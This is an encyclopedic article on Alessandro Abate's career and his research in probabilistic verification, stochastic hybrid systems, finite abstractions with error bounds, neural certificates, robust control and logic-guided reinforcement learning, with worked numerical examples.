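# Alessandro Abate: career and research in verification, control and AI safety

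## Padua, Berkeley and Stanford, 2002 to 2009: computing the probability that a system stays safe

Alessandro Abate (born 1978) is Professor of Verification and Control at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV). In 2026 he became Lead Scientific Adviser to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His best-known early result, from his doctoral years, is a method for computing the probability that a system stays safe under the best possible control.

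According to his *Bio Sketch*, Abate grew up in Padua and took a Laurea, the Italian university degree, in electrical engineering there in October 2002, having also studied at UC Berkeley and RWTH Aachen as an undergraduate. He returned to Berkeley to study systems and control theory under Shankar Sastry, earning an MS in May 2004 and a PhD in December 2007. During the doctorate he was also an International Fellow in the computer science laboratory of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park. He then became a postdoctoral researcher with Claire Tomlin at Stanford, a post that he dates in *Research Items* to the fall of 2007, shortly before he formally completed the PhD. He worked on systems biology in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with an affiliation to the medical school. The same kind of mathematical model can be used for both air traffic and cells.

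### From yes or no to a probability

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, instead of testing it on sample cases. For example, the requirement might be that a heater keep a room between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours. A hundred test runs without a failure would be encouraging, but the next run could still fail. Someone doing formal verification writes equations for the room and tries to prove that the temperature stays in that range in every run the equations allow. The proof applies to the real room only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately.

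The room is a small example of a stochastic hybrid system, a model that combines continuous quantities, discrete modes and chance. The temperature is continuous, and the heater has two modes, on and off. The model includes chance because random disturbances change the temperature and the heater may not respond to a command immediately.

The noise in such models is usually Gaussian, which has no upper limit, so a large enough shock could push any room out of any temperature band. With such noise, the answer to "Can the temperature ever leave the band?" is always yes, which makes the question useless. Probabilistic safety instead measures the probability that a system stays inside a chosen safe set for a given number of steps. If someone controls the heater, the problem is also to find the highest probability they can achieve and how to run the heater to achieve it.

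In the mid-2000s most work on this problem treated time as continuous and did not include a controller. Some researchers computed upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe set, and others approximated aircraft encounters by simpler random processes. *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2006), by Saurabh Amin, Abate, Maria Prandini, John Lygeros and Sastry, added a control input and treated time as a series of steps, which avoids some hard technical problems about which events have a well-defined probability. Two years later four of the five, including Abate and Prandini, published a fuller treatment in the journal *Automatica*, titled *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*.

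At each step of their model, the controller reads the current state (the mode and the continuous quantities) and picks an input. A random draw then determines the next mode, with probabilities that may depend on the state and the input. If the mode stays the same, a second draw from that mode's own distribution gives the new continuous values. If the mode changes, the second draw comes from a separate "reset" distribution. The model can represent a heater that responds late or one that switches to the wrong room. Because the next state depends only on the current state and input, the model is a controlled Markov process, so dynamic programming (solving a problem over time by working back from its end) applies.

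### The backward recursion

The safe set A contains the states that count as acceptable. (This is the 2008 notation; in 2006, A stood for the unsafe set.) The horizon N is the number of steps over which the system has to stay in A. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the system's current state, and here the rule may change from step to step. The task is to find the policy that maximizes the probability that the states at steps 0, 1, ..., N all lie in A.

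Trying every policy is hopeless. The 2006 thermostat example has 100 temperature values, two heater modes, two possible commands and 600 steps, which makes 2 to the power 120,000 policies, a number with more than 36,000 digits. The recursion needs only about 240,000 averages, because it starts at the last step and works backwards:

V_N(s) = 1 if s is in A, and 0 otherwise.

V_k(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of V_(k+1) at the next state, if s is in A, and 0 otherwise.

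V_0 is the best achievable safety probability because V_k(s) is the highest probability of staying in A from step k to step N, starting from state s at step k. The proof works backward from step N, where the probability is 1 if the system is in A and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the claim holds at step k+1. A system outside A at step k has already failed, so its value is 0. A system inside A takes an action and moves to a random next state, from which its highest probability of staying in A is V_(k+1) of that state. Averaging these values over the possible next states gives the highest probability achievable with that action, and the maximum over actions gives V_k(s). The claim therefore holds at step k, and by induction at step 0. The argument works because a choice made now does not restrict later choices, and because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

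A toy version of the room shows the arithmetic. It has two safe states, Warm and Cool, and a horizon of N = 2.

| State | Action | To Warm | To Cool | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | off | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Warm | on | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cool | off | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cool | on | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

At the last step, V_2 is 1 for Warm and for Cool. One step earlier:

- V_1(Warm) is the larger of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 for "off" and 0.8 for "on", so 1.0.
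- V_1(Cool) is the larger of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for "off" and 0.9 for "on", so 0.9.

And at the start:

- V_0(Warm) is the larger of 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 for "off" and 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 for "on", so 0.97.
- V_0(Cool) is the larger of 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 for "off" and 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 for "on", so 0.90.

The best policy is to leave the heater off when the room is Warm and turn it on when the room is Cool. Under this policy, a room that starts Warm must cool (probability 0.3) before it can fail (probability 0.1), so its probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which matches the earlier calculation.

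A designer can use the same values to find the starting states from which a controller can guarantee a given level of safety. If the required level is 0.95, Warm qualifies but Cool does not. Abate and colleagues call the set of qualifying states the maximal probabilistic safe set.

When the temperature can take any real value, the sum over next states becomes an integral and the proof gets harder. Abate and colleagues start by scoring each step 1 if the state is safe and 0 if not, then multiply the scores. The product is 1 exactly when every step is safe, so its expected value is the safety probability. The standard reference on stochastic control, by Bertsekas and Shreve, did not directly cover this kind of objective for a hybrid state, and much of the 2008 proof consists of checking that every function in the recursion has a well-defined expectation. A best policy always exists if there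 are finitely many actions, but with a continuum of actions the probability might approach a limit that no policy attains, so the theorem includes a condition that rules this out. The 2008 article also includes a second recursion, which minimises the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, and a proof that its values are exactly one minus those of the recursion above.

### The heating examples

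The 2006 example is one room with a thermostat, over 600 one-minute steps. A command to switch the heater takes effect with probability 0.8 at each step. A conventional rule (on below 70 °F, off above 80 °F) let some simulated temperatures stray outside the 70–80 °F band. Amin and colleagues then ran the recursion for three bands. Starting from a random temperature in the band and a random heater mode, the best achievable probabilities of staying inside for the full ten hours were:

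| Safe band | Best safety probability |
|---|---|
| 70–80 °F | 0.991 |
| 72–78 °F | 0.978 |
| 74–76 °F | 0.802 |

For the narrowest band, the probability of staying safe was at most about 0.86 from any starting point. The best policy also changed with time. For most of the run it switched the heater on well before the temperature neared the lower edge, but with one minute left it switched the heater on only close to the edge, because the temperature after the run ended didn't count.

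The reported probability of 0.802 over 600 steps is impossible with the listed parameters. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 °F per one-minute step, so the chance of landing inside a band 2 °F wide is at most 0.68 for a single step, whatever the controller does. Most likely, the parameter list contains a misprint or the computation used other values. The recursion is unaffected, but the three probabilities are not reliable for the room as described.

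The 2008 example looks sounder on this point. Two adjoining rooms each have a heater, but only one heater can run at a time. The outside temperature is 6 °C, and the goal is to keep both rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 60 steps of ten minutes. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.24 °C per step, which is small compared with the 4.5 °C band. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and switches the system to the wrong mode with probability 0.1. Even so, from a region of starting temperatures, the best policy keeps both rooms in the band with probability at least 0.97. The region grows as the required probability drops through 0.95 and 0.9 to 0.5, and it is lopsided because the cold outside pulls both temperatures down. Abate and colleagues also found that using the first step's rule at every step is nearly as safe as following the full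 policy, and one fixed rule is much easier to install than sixty.

They point out that the safe set can vary with time. An engineer who wants to steer a room towards 20 °C can shrink the safe band around 20 °C over time, which turns this control problem into a safety problem. The engineer can also limit wear on the heater by adding a count of past switches to the state and treating too high a count as unsafe.

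A computer cannot store V_k at infinitely many temperatures, so in 2006 the group used a grid of 100 values per room. Each added room multiplies the number of grid points by 100, so two rooms need 10,000 points for each heater mode and five rooms need ten billion. Neither publication bounded the gap between the grid's answer and the true probability, which is a weakness in a method meant for proofs. Abate worked on such error bounds in his next post, at Delft, where he, Katoen and colleagues approximated stochastic hybrid systems by finite Markov chains.

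In 2024 the 2006 paper won the Test-of-Time Award from Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), the conference where it first appeared. A committee of three specialists gives the award to work from 2014 or earlier that proved "most visionary and impactful". The paper's new contributions were a discrete-time model with a controller and a procedure for computing the best safety probability. The University of Oxford's *Influential paper receives HSCC Test-of-Time Award* goes too far in crediting it with laying the foundations of stochastic hybrid systems as a class of models. The paper itself cites continuous-time versions by other researchers, including one from 2000 with Lygeros and Sastry among its authors. The university also reports industrial uses in autonomous systems and smart energy but doesn't name any. Commenting on the award, Abate traced the work to his doctoral studies and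 added that "there is still so much more to understand and to develop".

### Boxes and fly cells

Alongside this work, Abate and Ashish Tiwari of SRI looked for simple regions that a system never leaves once inside, a problem that did not involve probabilities. *Box Invariance of Hybrid and Switched Systems* (Abate and Tiwari, 2006) applied the idea to a model of blood glucose while Abate was a doctoral student. *Box invariance in biologically-inspired dynamical systems* (Abate, Tiwari and Sastry, 2009) developed the general theory.

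A system is box invariant if there is a box around its equilibrium, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and the motion on every face of the box points inwards or along the face. If the box contains no unsafe state, a system that starts inside it will always stay safe, and this can be proved without computing the system's path. Biological models often have such boxes because their variables tend to be concentrations, which cannot fall below zero and usually decay or stay conserved.

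In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables. A naive test checks every corner of the box, and the number of corners doubles with each new variable. Abate, Tiwari and Sastry instead take the matrix of weights, replace every entry off the diagonal with its absolute value, and check whether multiplying the new matrix by some vector of positive numbers gives a vector with no positive entries. If it does, the positive numbers are the half-widths of a box that passes the test. The running time of this method grows only with the cube of the number of variables.

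Some stable systems fail the test. In their counterexample, two variables spiral in towards zero, with rates −x₁ + 10x₂ and −10x₁ − x₂. A box would need its first half-width to be at least ten times the second and the second at least ten times the first, which is impossible. Nonlinear models are harder. For one class common in biochemistry, even checking a given box is co-NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists. Many practical cases can still be solved. For a model of phytoplankton growth, six inequalities are enough to find a box. Another example is a hybrid system that models bacteria becoming resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline, in which resistance genes switch between two rates of activity.

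The Stanford post brought Abate closer to experimental biology. *Cell packing influences planar cell polarity signaling*, by Dali Ma, Abate, Tomlin, Jeffrey Axelrod and two others, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2008. Planar cell polarity is the process by which cells in a sheet of tissue align in the same direction, as the hairs on a fly's wing do. The paper's finding is that the way cells pack together affects the signals by which they align. Abate left Stanford in May 2009 and started as an assistant professor at TU Delft the following month.

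## Delft, 2009 to 2013: finite models with proven error bounds

Abate worked at the Delft Center for Systems and Control until mid-2013, when he moved to Oxford as a university lecturer. In Delft he held a 2009 Veni grant from the Dutch research council, NWO, and a Marie Curie Fellowship from the European Commission. He also took part in MoVeS, an EU project on the modelling, verification and control of complex systems, applied to power networks. From 2010 to 2012 he worked with TU Delft's student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic-biology competition.

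His main problem in Delft, which came directly from the Berkeley work, was that the backward recursion rarely has an exact solution on a continuous state space. In *Computable analysis and control synthesis over complex dynamical systems via formal verification*, Abate (2013) named two difficulties with approximating it: the unknown error and the growth in computation with the number of variables. He addressed the first with a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that stands in for a continuous one, ideally with a proven bound on the error. The growth in computation proved harder to address.

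### From a continuous system to a Markov chain

Abate, Lygeros, Prandini and Joost-Pieter Katoen published the basic method in 2010. Katoen is a co-author of a standard textbook on model checking, the automatic checking of finite models against a stated requirement. Sadegh Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, one of Abate's doctoral students, then extended the method. In its simplest form it has no controller and five steps:

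1. Divide the safe set A into cells that do not overlap.
2. Choose one representative point in each cell. Any point will do.
3. Make each cell a state of a Markov chain, and add one more state for everything outside A. The chain can never leave this extra state.
4. For each pair of cells, compute the probability that the original system, starting from the first cell's representative point, lands anywhere in the second cell. Whatever probability remains is the chance of leaving A.
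5. Run the backward recursion on the chain, where sums replace the integrals.

For example, suppose the safe set runs from 0 to 1. If the current value is x, the next value has a normal distribution with mean 0.25 + 0.5x and standard deviation 0.25. Two cells, with representative points 0.25 and 0.75, give this chain:

| From | To lower half | To upper half | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 0.625 | 0.302 | 0.073 |
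| Upper half | 0.302 | 0.625 | 0.073 |

From either cell, the chain stays safe for one step with probability 0.927 and for two steps with probability 0.927² = 0.859. In the original system, the two-step probability depends on the exact starting value. It is about 0.890 from the middle of the band and about 0.775 from either edge, so the chain's result is off by up to 0.084.

### The error bound

Normally nobody knows the true probability, so the method needs a limit on the error that does not depend on it. The 2010 result, which Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification of Stochastic Processes*, took as their starting point, is:

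error ≤ N × h × L(A) × d

N is the number of steps and L(A) is the volume of the safe set (its length, if there is only one variable). The cell diameter d is the largest distance between two points in the same cell. The constant h limits how fast the transition density (the probability density of the next state) can change as the current state changes.

The formula comes from comparing two states in the same cell. Their densities at any given next state differ by at most h × d. Over the whole safe set these differences add up to at most h × L(A) × d, and since no safety probability is greater than 1, the safety probabilities of the two states differ by no more than that. Replacing a state by its representative point therefore adds an error of at most h × L(A) × d at each step. The recursion only averages the errors from later steps, so they do not grow, and the total error over N steps is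 at most N × h × L(A) × d.

In the two-cell example, h is about 1.94, so the bound is 2 × 1.94 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.94. This bound is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The actual worst error is 0.084. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take 388 cells.

Once the error bound is small, an engineer can use the approximate answer to prove that a system is safe enough. Suppose the safety probability must be at least 0.95 and the error bound is 0.01. If the engineer accepts only the starting cells for which the chain gives at least 0.96, every accepted state has a true probability of at least 0.95. The engineer may reject some states that are safe enough, but never one whose true probability is 0.97 or more.

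### Why the grids become too large

If N = 10, h × L(A) = 5 and the target error is 0.01, the cell diameter d must be at most 0.01 / 50 = 0.0002. For one variable on a unit interval, the grid needs 5,000 cells, which is manageable. For three variables in a unit cube, d is the diagonal of a cubic cell with sides of about 0.000115, so the grid needs about 650 billion cells. The chain also needs a transition probability for each pair of cells, so even 5,000 cells require 25 million probabilities.

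Computing times rise accordingly. Abate's 2013 slides include an earlier test on two heated rooms, in which the temperatures had to pass through one region and then reach another while avoiding a third. Each refinement halved the width of the cells in both rooms:

| States in the chain | Time |
|---|---|
| 400 | 29.5 seconds |
| 1,600 | 467 seconds |
| 6,400 | 5,695 seconds |

Most of this time went into building the chain. Checking the requirement on the finished chain was comparatively quick.

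### Adaptive gridding

The basic bound uses a single h for the whole safe set, so every cell must be small enough for the place where the density changes fastest. Soudjani and Abate instead computed an error for each cell from its diameter and how fast the density changes within it. The largest of these errors, multiplied by N, bounds the error of the whole chain.

Their algorithm starts with a coarse grid and computes the error in every cell. If the bound is above the target, it cuts the worst cell in half across its longest side, recomputes the errors and repeats. The grid therefore becomes fine only where larger cells would produce too much error. Cutting a cell along every axis at once would reduce the error faster, but in six dimensions it would replace one cell with 64, and the priority was to save memory. A single cut shrinks a cell's diameter less in higher dimensions, and may leave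 as much as 87% of it with three variables and 94% with six.

A second version cuts every cell above the target in the same round and uses a looser bound that takes less computation to update. It produces more cells, but it was faster for strict targets and larger models.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate tested the first version on randomly generated linear systems with two, three and four variables, over ten steps. For the same error bound, the adaptive grid always had fewer cells than the uniform one. They also compared the two adaptive versions on systems with up to six variables, but with six, the smallest error bound they plotted was about 0.3.

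Their case study was a model of gene regulation, in which a gene switches between active and inactive, an active gene produces messenger RNA, and the RNA produces a protein. The question was whether the concentrations would stay within 10% of their usual levels for ten steps. In a hybrid version, with two modes for the gene and continuous values for the RNA and the protein, the results were:

| Grid | Cells | Error bound | Computing time |
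|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,800 | 53.67 | 5.84 hours |
| Adaptive | 3,504 | 14.47 | 87 seconds |

The adaptive grid had nearly twice as many cells, so the smaller bound is not all due to better placement. The time difference is more impressive, although the 5.84 hours were spent computing local errors for the uniform grid, which itself takes no time to generate. Neither bound is usable, because an error bound above 1 gives no information about a probability. A sharper formula, applied afterwards, only reduced the adaptive bound to 5.21, and the computed safety probabilities were all below 0.03. The random systems are better evidence for the method, because their bounds were often below 1.

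The error bound also depends on the shape of the cells. In the full three-variable gene model, the safe range for the protein is over a hundred times as wide as the range for the active gene. A uniform grid of 64 cells with the same elongated proportions gave a bound of 1,577, while 41 nearly cubic cells gave a bound of 90. Soudjani and Abate therefore rescaled the variables to comparable ranges before running the adaptive algorithm.

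Soudjani's doctoral thesis, *Formal Abstractions for Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2014), extended the approach in several ways. For systems with a controller, the method divides the range of control inputs as well as the states, which produces a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which a controller chooses an action at each step. The best policy for this finite model can also be used on the original system, with a bound on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Another chapter covers systems in which some variables have no noise. The basic bound fails for these systems because no finite h exists, so Soudjani first worked out which states are possible given the noiseless variables and then computed probabilities over those states alone.

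### FAUST2 and later tools

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) turned these procedures into free software called *FAUST2*. The user describes a system in MATLAB and sets the largest acceptable error. FAUST2 then builds the grid, computes the transition probabilities and produces a Markov chain or a Markov decision process. According to the project's SourceForge page, it can export the result to the model checkers PRISM and MRMC or compute properties such as safety directly. The user no longer has to derive a grid by hand, but a small error limit still requires a huge grid when the system has many dimensions.

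Later work addressed the size of the models in other ways. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) used factored representations, which exploit the fact that each variable may depend directly on only a few others. *StocHy* (2019) reimplemented uniform and adaptive gridding in C++, with storage suited to tables that are mostly zeros. Abate's Oxford group also began using learned certificates, which can avoid a large grid.

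### Thermostats on the power grid

MoVeS's work on power networks led to a larger version of the heated-room problem. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Heaters and air conditioners can help by switching off early, because a building keeps its temperature for a while. To use them, an operator needs to predict the total consumption of a large number of thermostat-controlled devices, each switching on and off somewhat randomly.

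Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate built the prediction in two steps. First they divided the temperature range of a single thermostat into cells and obtained a Markov chain, as before. A thermostat switches abruptly at a threshold, which can make the transition density jump. The local error bounds were useful here because they still work if the edge of a cell lies exactly on the jump.

The second step combines the chains. A thousand thermostats with 100 states each have 100 to the power 1,000 joint states, far too many to list. If the devices are identical, however, only the number in each state matters, so 100 counts describe the whole population. The thesis bounds the error from both steps. It then uses the combined model to adjust the thermostats' temperature setting so that total consumption follows a target. Real devices differ, and the pair treated mixed populations in separate work.

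### Timetables and max-plus-linear systems

Abate's second line of research in Delft, with his doctoral student Dieky Adzkiya and his colleague Bart De Schutter, concerned systems in which the unknowns are the times of events. Suppose a train can leave station 1 only after the previous train from there has completed a 50-minute round trip and a connecting train from station 2 has arrived, which takes 40 minutes. If x₁(k) and x₂(k) are the times of the k-th departures from the two stations, then:

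x₁(k+1) = max(x₁(k) + 50, x₂(k) + 40)

If the last trains left station 1 at 12:00 and station 2 at 12:05, the next train leaves station 1 at 12:50, the later of 12:50 and 12:45. If the train from station 2 had left at 12:15, the next departure from station 1 would be at 12:55.

Such a system is max-plus-linear. In max-plus algebra, taking a maximum replaces addition, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication, so the equation above has the same form as a linear one. The equation also suggests how to divide the possible timings into regions. When station 2 runs more than ten minutes behind station 1, the connecting train determines the next departure, and otherwise the round trip does. Within each region, the rule only adds a constant.

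In the summer of 2012, Adzkiya and Abate released VeriSiMPL ("Verification via biSimulations of Max-Plus Linear Models"), a tool for verifying these models. A bisimulation pairs the states of two models so that every step in one has a matching step in the other, so a proof about a small model also holds for a large one. In *Selected Publications*, Abate also lists a 2015 paper with Adzkiya and De Schutter on computing which timings a system can reach. In 2016, Soudjani, Adzkiya and Abate combined the two lines of research in a paper on max-plus-linear systems with random timings.

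### The Delft doctoral students

Two other doctoral students worked with Abate in this period. Ilya Tkachev studied requirements with no time limit. The basic error bound is no help for these because it grows with N. One of his examples was the probability that a company reaches a high level of capital without first going bankrupt. Sofie Haesaert began in 2012, and her work with Abate and Paul Van den Hof combined verification with measured data.

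Soudjani defended his thesis in November 2014, after Abate had left for Oxford, and followed him there as a research associate in 2015. According to OXCAV's *Current and Former Members*, he was then a postdoctoral researcher at a Max Planck Institute and became a lecturer at Newcastle University. Haesaert visited Oxford as a doctoral student, went to Caltech as a postdoctoral researcher and became an assistant professor at TU Eindhoven.

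## Oxford since 2013: a research group that combines verification with machine learning

Abate joined Oxford's Department of Computer Science as a University Lecturer and later became Associate Professor, then Professor of Verification and Control. His biography doesn't date these promotions, but he was a professor by November 2023, when the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) named him a Fellow in its class of 2024. The University of Oxford's *IEEE Fellowship awarded to Department of Computer Science Professor* gives the citation as "verification and control of stochastic hybrid systems", which was also the subject of his doctorate. He has also been Fellow and Tutor at St Hugh's College, a Faculty Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute and Deputy Head of Department. Cambridge elected him to a chair in 2026, but he will stay with his Oxford college until the end of 2027,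 according to St Hugh's College's *St Hugh’s Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering at Cambridge* (2026).

### The group and its collaborators

OXCAV describes its field as safe AI and assured autonomy. Its members verify and control models they build from physical laws or learn from data. The group's members page, which seems to date from early 2025, lists Abate, six postdoctoral researchers and sixteen doctoral students. Several students have a second supervisor elsewhere in Oxford.

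Public bodies and companies have funded the group's work. Abate's list in *Research Interests* includes the European Commission, Innovate UK, the French grid operator RTE, EDF, Toyota, Denso and NVIDIA. One of the group's postdoctoral posts is part of a project of ARIA, a British research-funding agency. According to OXCAV, former members have gone mostly to universities, including Imperial College London, Birmingham, Edinburgh, Aberdeen and the Technical University of Denmark. One went to Microsoft Research in New York and another to TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation.

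The group still works on heating and power. Joe Brown, a doctoral student, and colleagues including Abate used smart-meter data to estimate how well houses hold their heat. Their paper was a runner-up for the best-paper prize at the BuildSys conference in 2020. Other papers deal with solar panels, electric cars and when to clean a biomass boiler.

Abate has written papers on probabilistic verification with Marta Kwiatkowska and Dave Parker, two of the creators of the model checker PRISM. His work with Michael Wooldridge concerns games. *Rational Verification* (2021), written with Wooldridge, Kwiatkowska and others, treats a system as a set of agents that each pursue a goal. Ordinary verification covers every possible behaviour, whereas rational verification covers only the equilibria, outcomes in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour. Suppose two cars approach a junction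 and each can stop or go. A crash is possible, so the system fails ordinary verification. If both drivers prefer waiting to crashing, "both go" is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better by stopping. Rational verification therefore excludes the crash, but this result holds only if the model describes the drivers' goals correctly.

Abate worked with Daniel Kroening, a specialist in software verification, on program synthesis and learning, and with Thom Badings and Nils Jansen on control under uncertainty. These collaborations produced much of the group's best-known work.

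### From grids to certificates

Abate's keynote abstract, *Learning and Verification of complex systems*, says that standard verification rarely yields results about a whole system and scales poorly to large models. The Delft grids had this scaling problem. A certificate, which is a mathematical function whose checkable properties prove that a system is stable or safe, avoids the need for a grid but is difficult to find.

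Abate's group finds certificates by counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop in which one program proposes a solution and another proves it correct or returns a case where it fails. The technique came from program synthesis, the automatic writing of software. Abate, Kroening and colleagues had used it to design digital controllers for physical machines. Their method allowed for rounding errors in the controller's arithmetic, which can make a theoretically correct design unsafe when it runs on a cheap chip.

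A small system shows how the loop finds a certificate:

x' = −x + 4y, y' = −y

Here x' and y' are the rates of change of x and y. Every path settles at (0, 0), and the aim is to prove this without computing any paths. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. It is zero at (0, 0), is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy until it hangs still.

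The obvious candidate is x² + y², the squared distance from the resting point. Its rate of change is 2x·x' + 2y·y' = −2x² + 8xy − 2y², which is +4 at (1, 1). The candidate fails because a path starting there first moves away from the resting point, with x rising from 1 to about 1.9 before it falls. The system is still stable, so the failure shows only that this candidate doesn't work.

Now let the proposing program try functions of the form x² + cy², whose rate of change is −2x² + 8xy − 2cy². Each failure rules out some values of c:

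| Candidate | Result of the check | What c must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Fails at (1, 1), rate +4 | c > 3 |
| x² + 3.5y² | Fails at (2, 1), rate +1 | c > 4 |
| x² + 5y² | Proved | |

The last candidate works because its rate of change equals −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at (0, 0). Two counterexamples were enough to find the exact condition on c.

The same function can also prove safety. It equals 6 at (1, 1) and can only decrease, so x² never exceeds 6 and x stays below 2.45. If the unsafe states begin at x = 3, a path from (1, 1) never reaches them. A function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones in this way is called a barrier certificate.

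### Fossil

Fossil is the group's software for running this loop. Alec Edwards, Andrea Peruffo and Abate wrote the current version, Fossil 2.0; Edwards was a doctoral student of Abate's in OXCAV. The tool works in four steps:

1. The user supplies the system's equations, the region of interest and the property to prove.
2. Fossil trains a small neural network on sample points, with a penalty wherever the network breaks one of the certificate's conditions.
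3. It turns the network into a formula, and a solver searches the whole region for a point that breaks a condition.
4. If the solver finds such a point, Fossil adds it and some related points to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

The function x² + 5y² is a tiny neural network in which two neurons square their inputs and the output layer weights the results by 1 and 5. Larger networks can represent certificates that nobody would guess by hand.

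A badly trained network wastes time but cannot lead to a false certificate, because the solver checks every point in the region, not only the samples. Fossil can use Z3, which handles polynomials exactly, or dReal, which also handles functions such as sines and exponentials. dReal works to a small tolerance, so it may report a violation that doesn't exist, but when it proves there is no violation, the proof is reliable.

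*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2021), by Peruffo, Daniele Ahmed and Abate, compared the approach with earlier methods for finding barrier certificates. The approach was up to a hundred times as fast in tests on models with up to eight variables. Fossil 2.0 added support for systems that move in discrete steps, for designing controllers together with their certificates, and for more complex requirements, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles and then staying there. The Fossil 2.0 paper won the repeatability award for tool papers at HSCC in 2024, according to OXCAV. An article on the tool's design, use and impact followed in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2026.

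Eight variables is a lot for a method that uses a grid, but few for a model of an aircraft or a power network. The solver's computation can grow very steeply with the number of variables and the size of the neural network. The loop may also never finish, and if it finds no certificate, the user learns nothing about whether the system is safe.

The other limit is the accuracy of the equations. If the 4 in the example should have been 5, the system would still be stable, but x² + 5y² would no longer prove it, since its rate of change at (5, 2) would be +10. The certificate would need c above 6.25. An engineer who is unsure of the number can choose a larger c, and c = 10 covers any value of that number from 0 to 6.3. This margin helps only with errors that the engineer has thought of. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), another paper from the group, shows how to learn a certificate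 from recorded paths of the system instead of its equations. The guarantee is weaker, since it only limits, at a stated confidence, the probability that the certificate fails for a new path.

### Control when the noise is unknown

The recursion from Berkeley and the grids from Delft both required knowing the probability distribution of the noise. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, by Badings, Abate, Jansen, Parker and two others, uses measured samples of the noise instead. It was a Distinguished Paper at AAAI-22, a leading AI conference that received almost 10,000 submissions that year.

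The method is for linear systems. It divides the state space into cells, as the Delft method did, but defines the actions differently. Each action aims at the centre of one cell, which the system would reach exactly in the next step if there were no noise. The action is available in a cell only if the controller can hit the target from everywhere in that cell. The next state is therefore the target plus noise, wherever in the cell the system started. This removes the error that the Delft method introduced by replacing each cell with one representative point, but the system must respond strongly enough to its controls for such actions to exist.

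The remaining unknown is the probability that the noise carries the system from the target into each of the other cells. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 noise samples would leave it in the intended cell. The true probability is probably near 0.9, but a proof needs a range. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that is simpler and looser than the one in the paper, gives 0.85 to 0.95 with 99% confidence. A large model may need a million such ranges to be right at once. With the same samples and 99% confidence that all of them are right, the range widens only to about 0.80 to 1.00, and more samples would narrow it.

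The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The planner assumes the worst values that the ranges allow. Take an action with these possible results, where the last column is the chance of eventually reaching the goal:

| Next state | Estimated probability | Range | Chance of success from there |
|---|---|---|---|
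| Goal | 0.90 | 0.85–0.95 | 1 |
| Neighbouring cell | 0.07 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.8 |
| Crash | 0.03 | 0–0.06 | 0 |

The estimates alone give a success probability of 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.956. In the worst case, the probability is 0.06 for the crash, 0.85 for the goal and the remaining 0.09 for the neighbouring cell, which gives 0.85 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.922. The planner chooses the action with the highest worst-case success probability. If all the ranges are right, the real system succeeds with at least the computed probability.

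In one experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a target among obstacles in turbulent air. The computed controller steered it along a short, narrow route when turbulence was weak and a longer, safer one when it was strong. Some of the models in the experiments had millions of states or transitions, so the method did not avoid the growth of the grid.

It also assumes that the samples come from the same noise that the system will meet in use. If engineers test a drone only on calm days, the guarantee does not cover storms. A follow-up at AAAI in 2023, *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, addressed a different limitation, uncertainty about the system's parameters, such as a drone's mass. More noise samples cannot reveal the mass, so the method considers every value in a given range and plans for the worst one.

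### Reinforcement learning with a written requirement

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by rewarding results. It needs no model in advance, but somebody has to choose the rewards, and a careless choice can teach the wrong behaviour. Hosein Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate replaced the hand-written reward with a requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". They describe the method most fully in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2023).

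Suppose a warehouse robot must visit the charger and the loading bay again and again, and never enter the stairwell. A program translates this requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress by reading the events of a run. Entering the stairwell sends the automaton to a state from which it can never recover. Otherwise the robot earns a reward for reaching the charger or the bay. After earning a reward at one, it gets nothing more there until it has visited the other, so it can't collect endless rewards by sitting at the charger.

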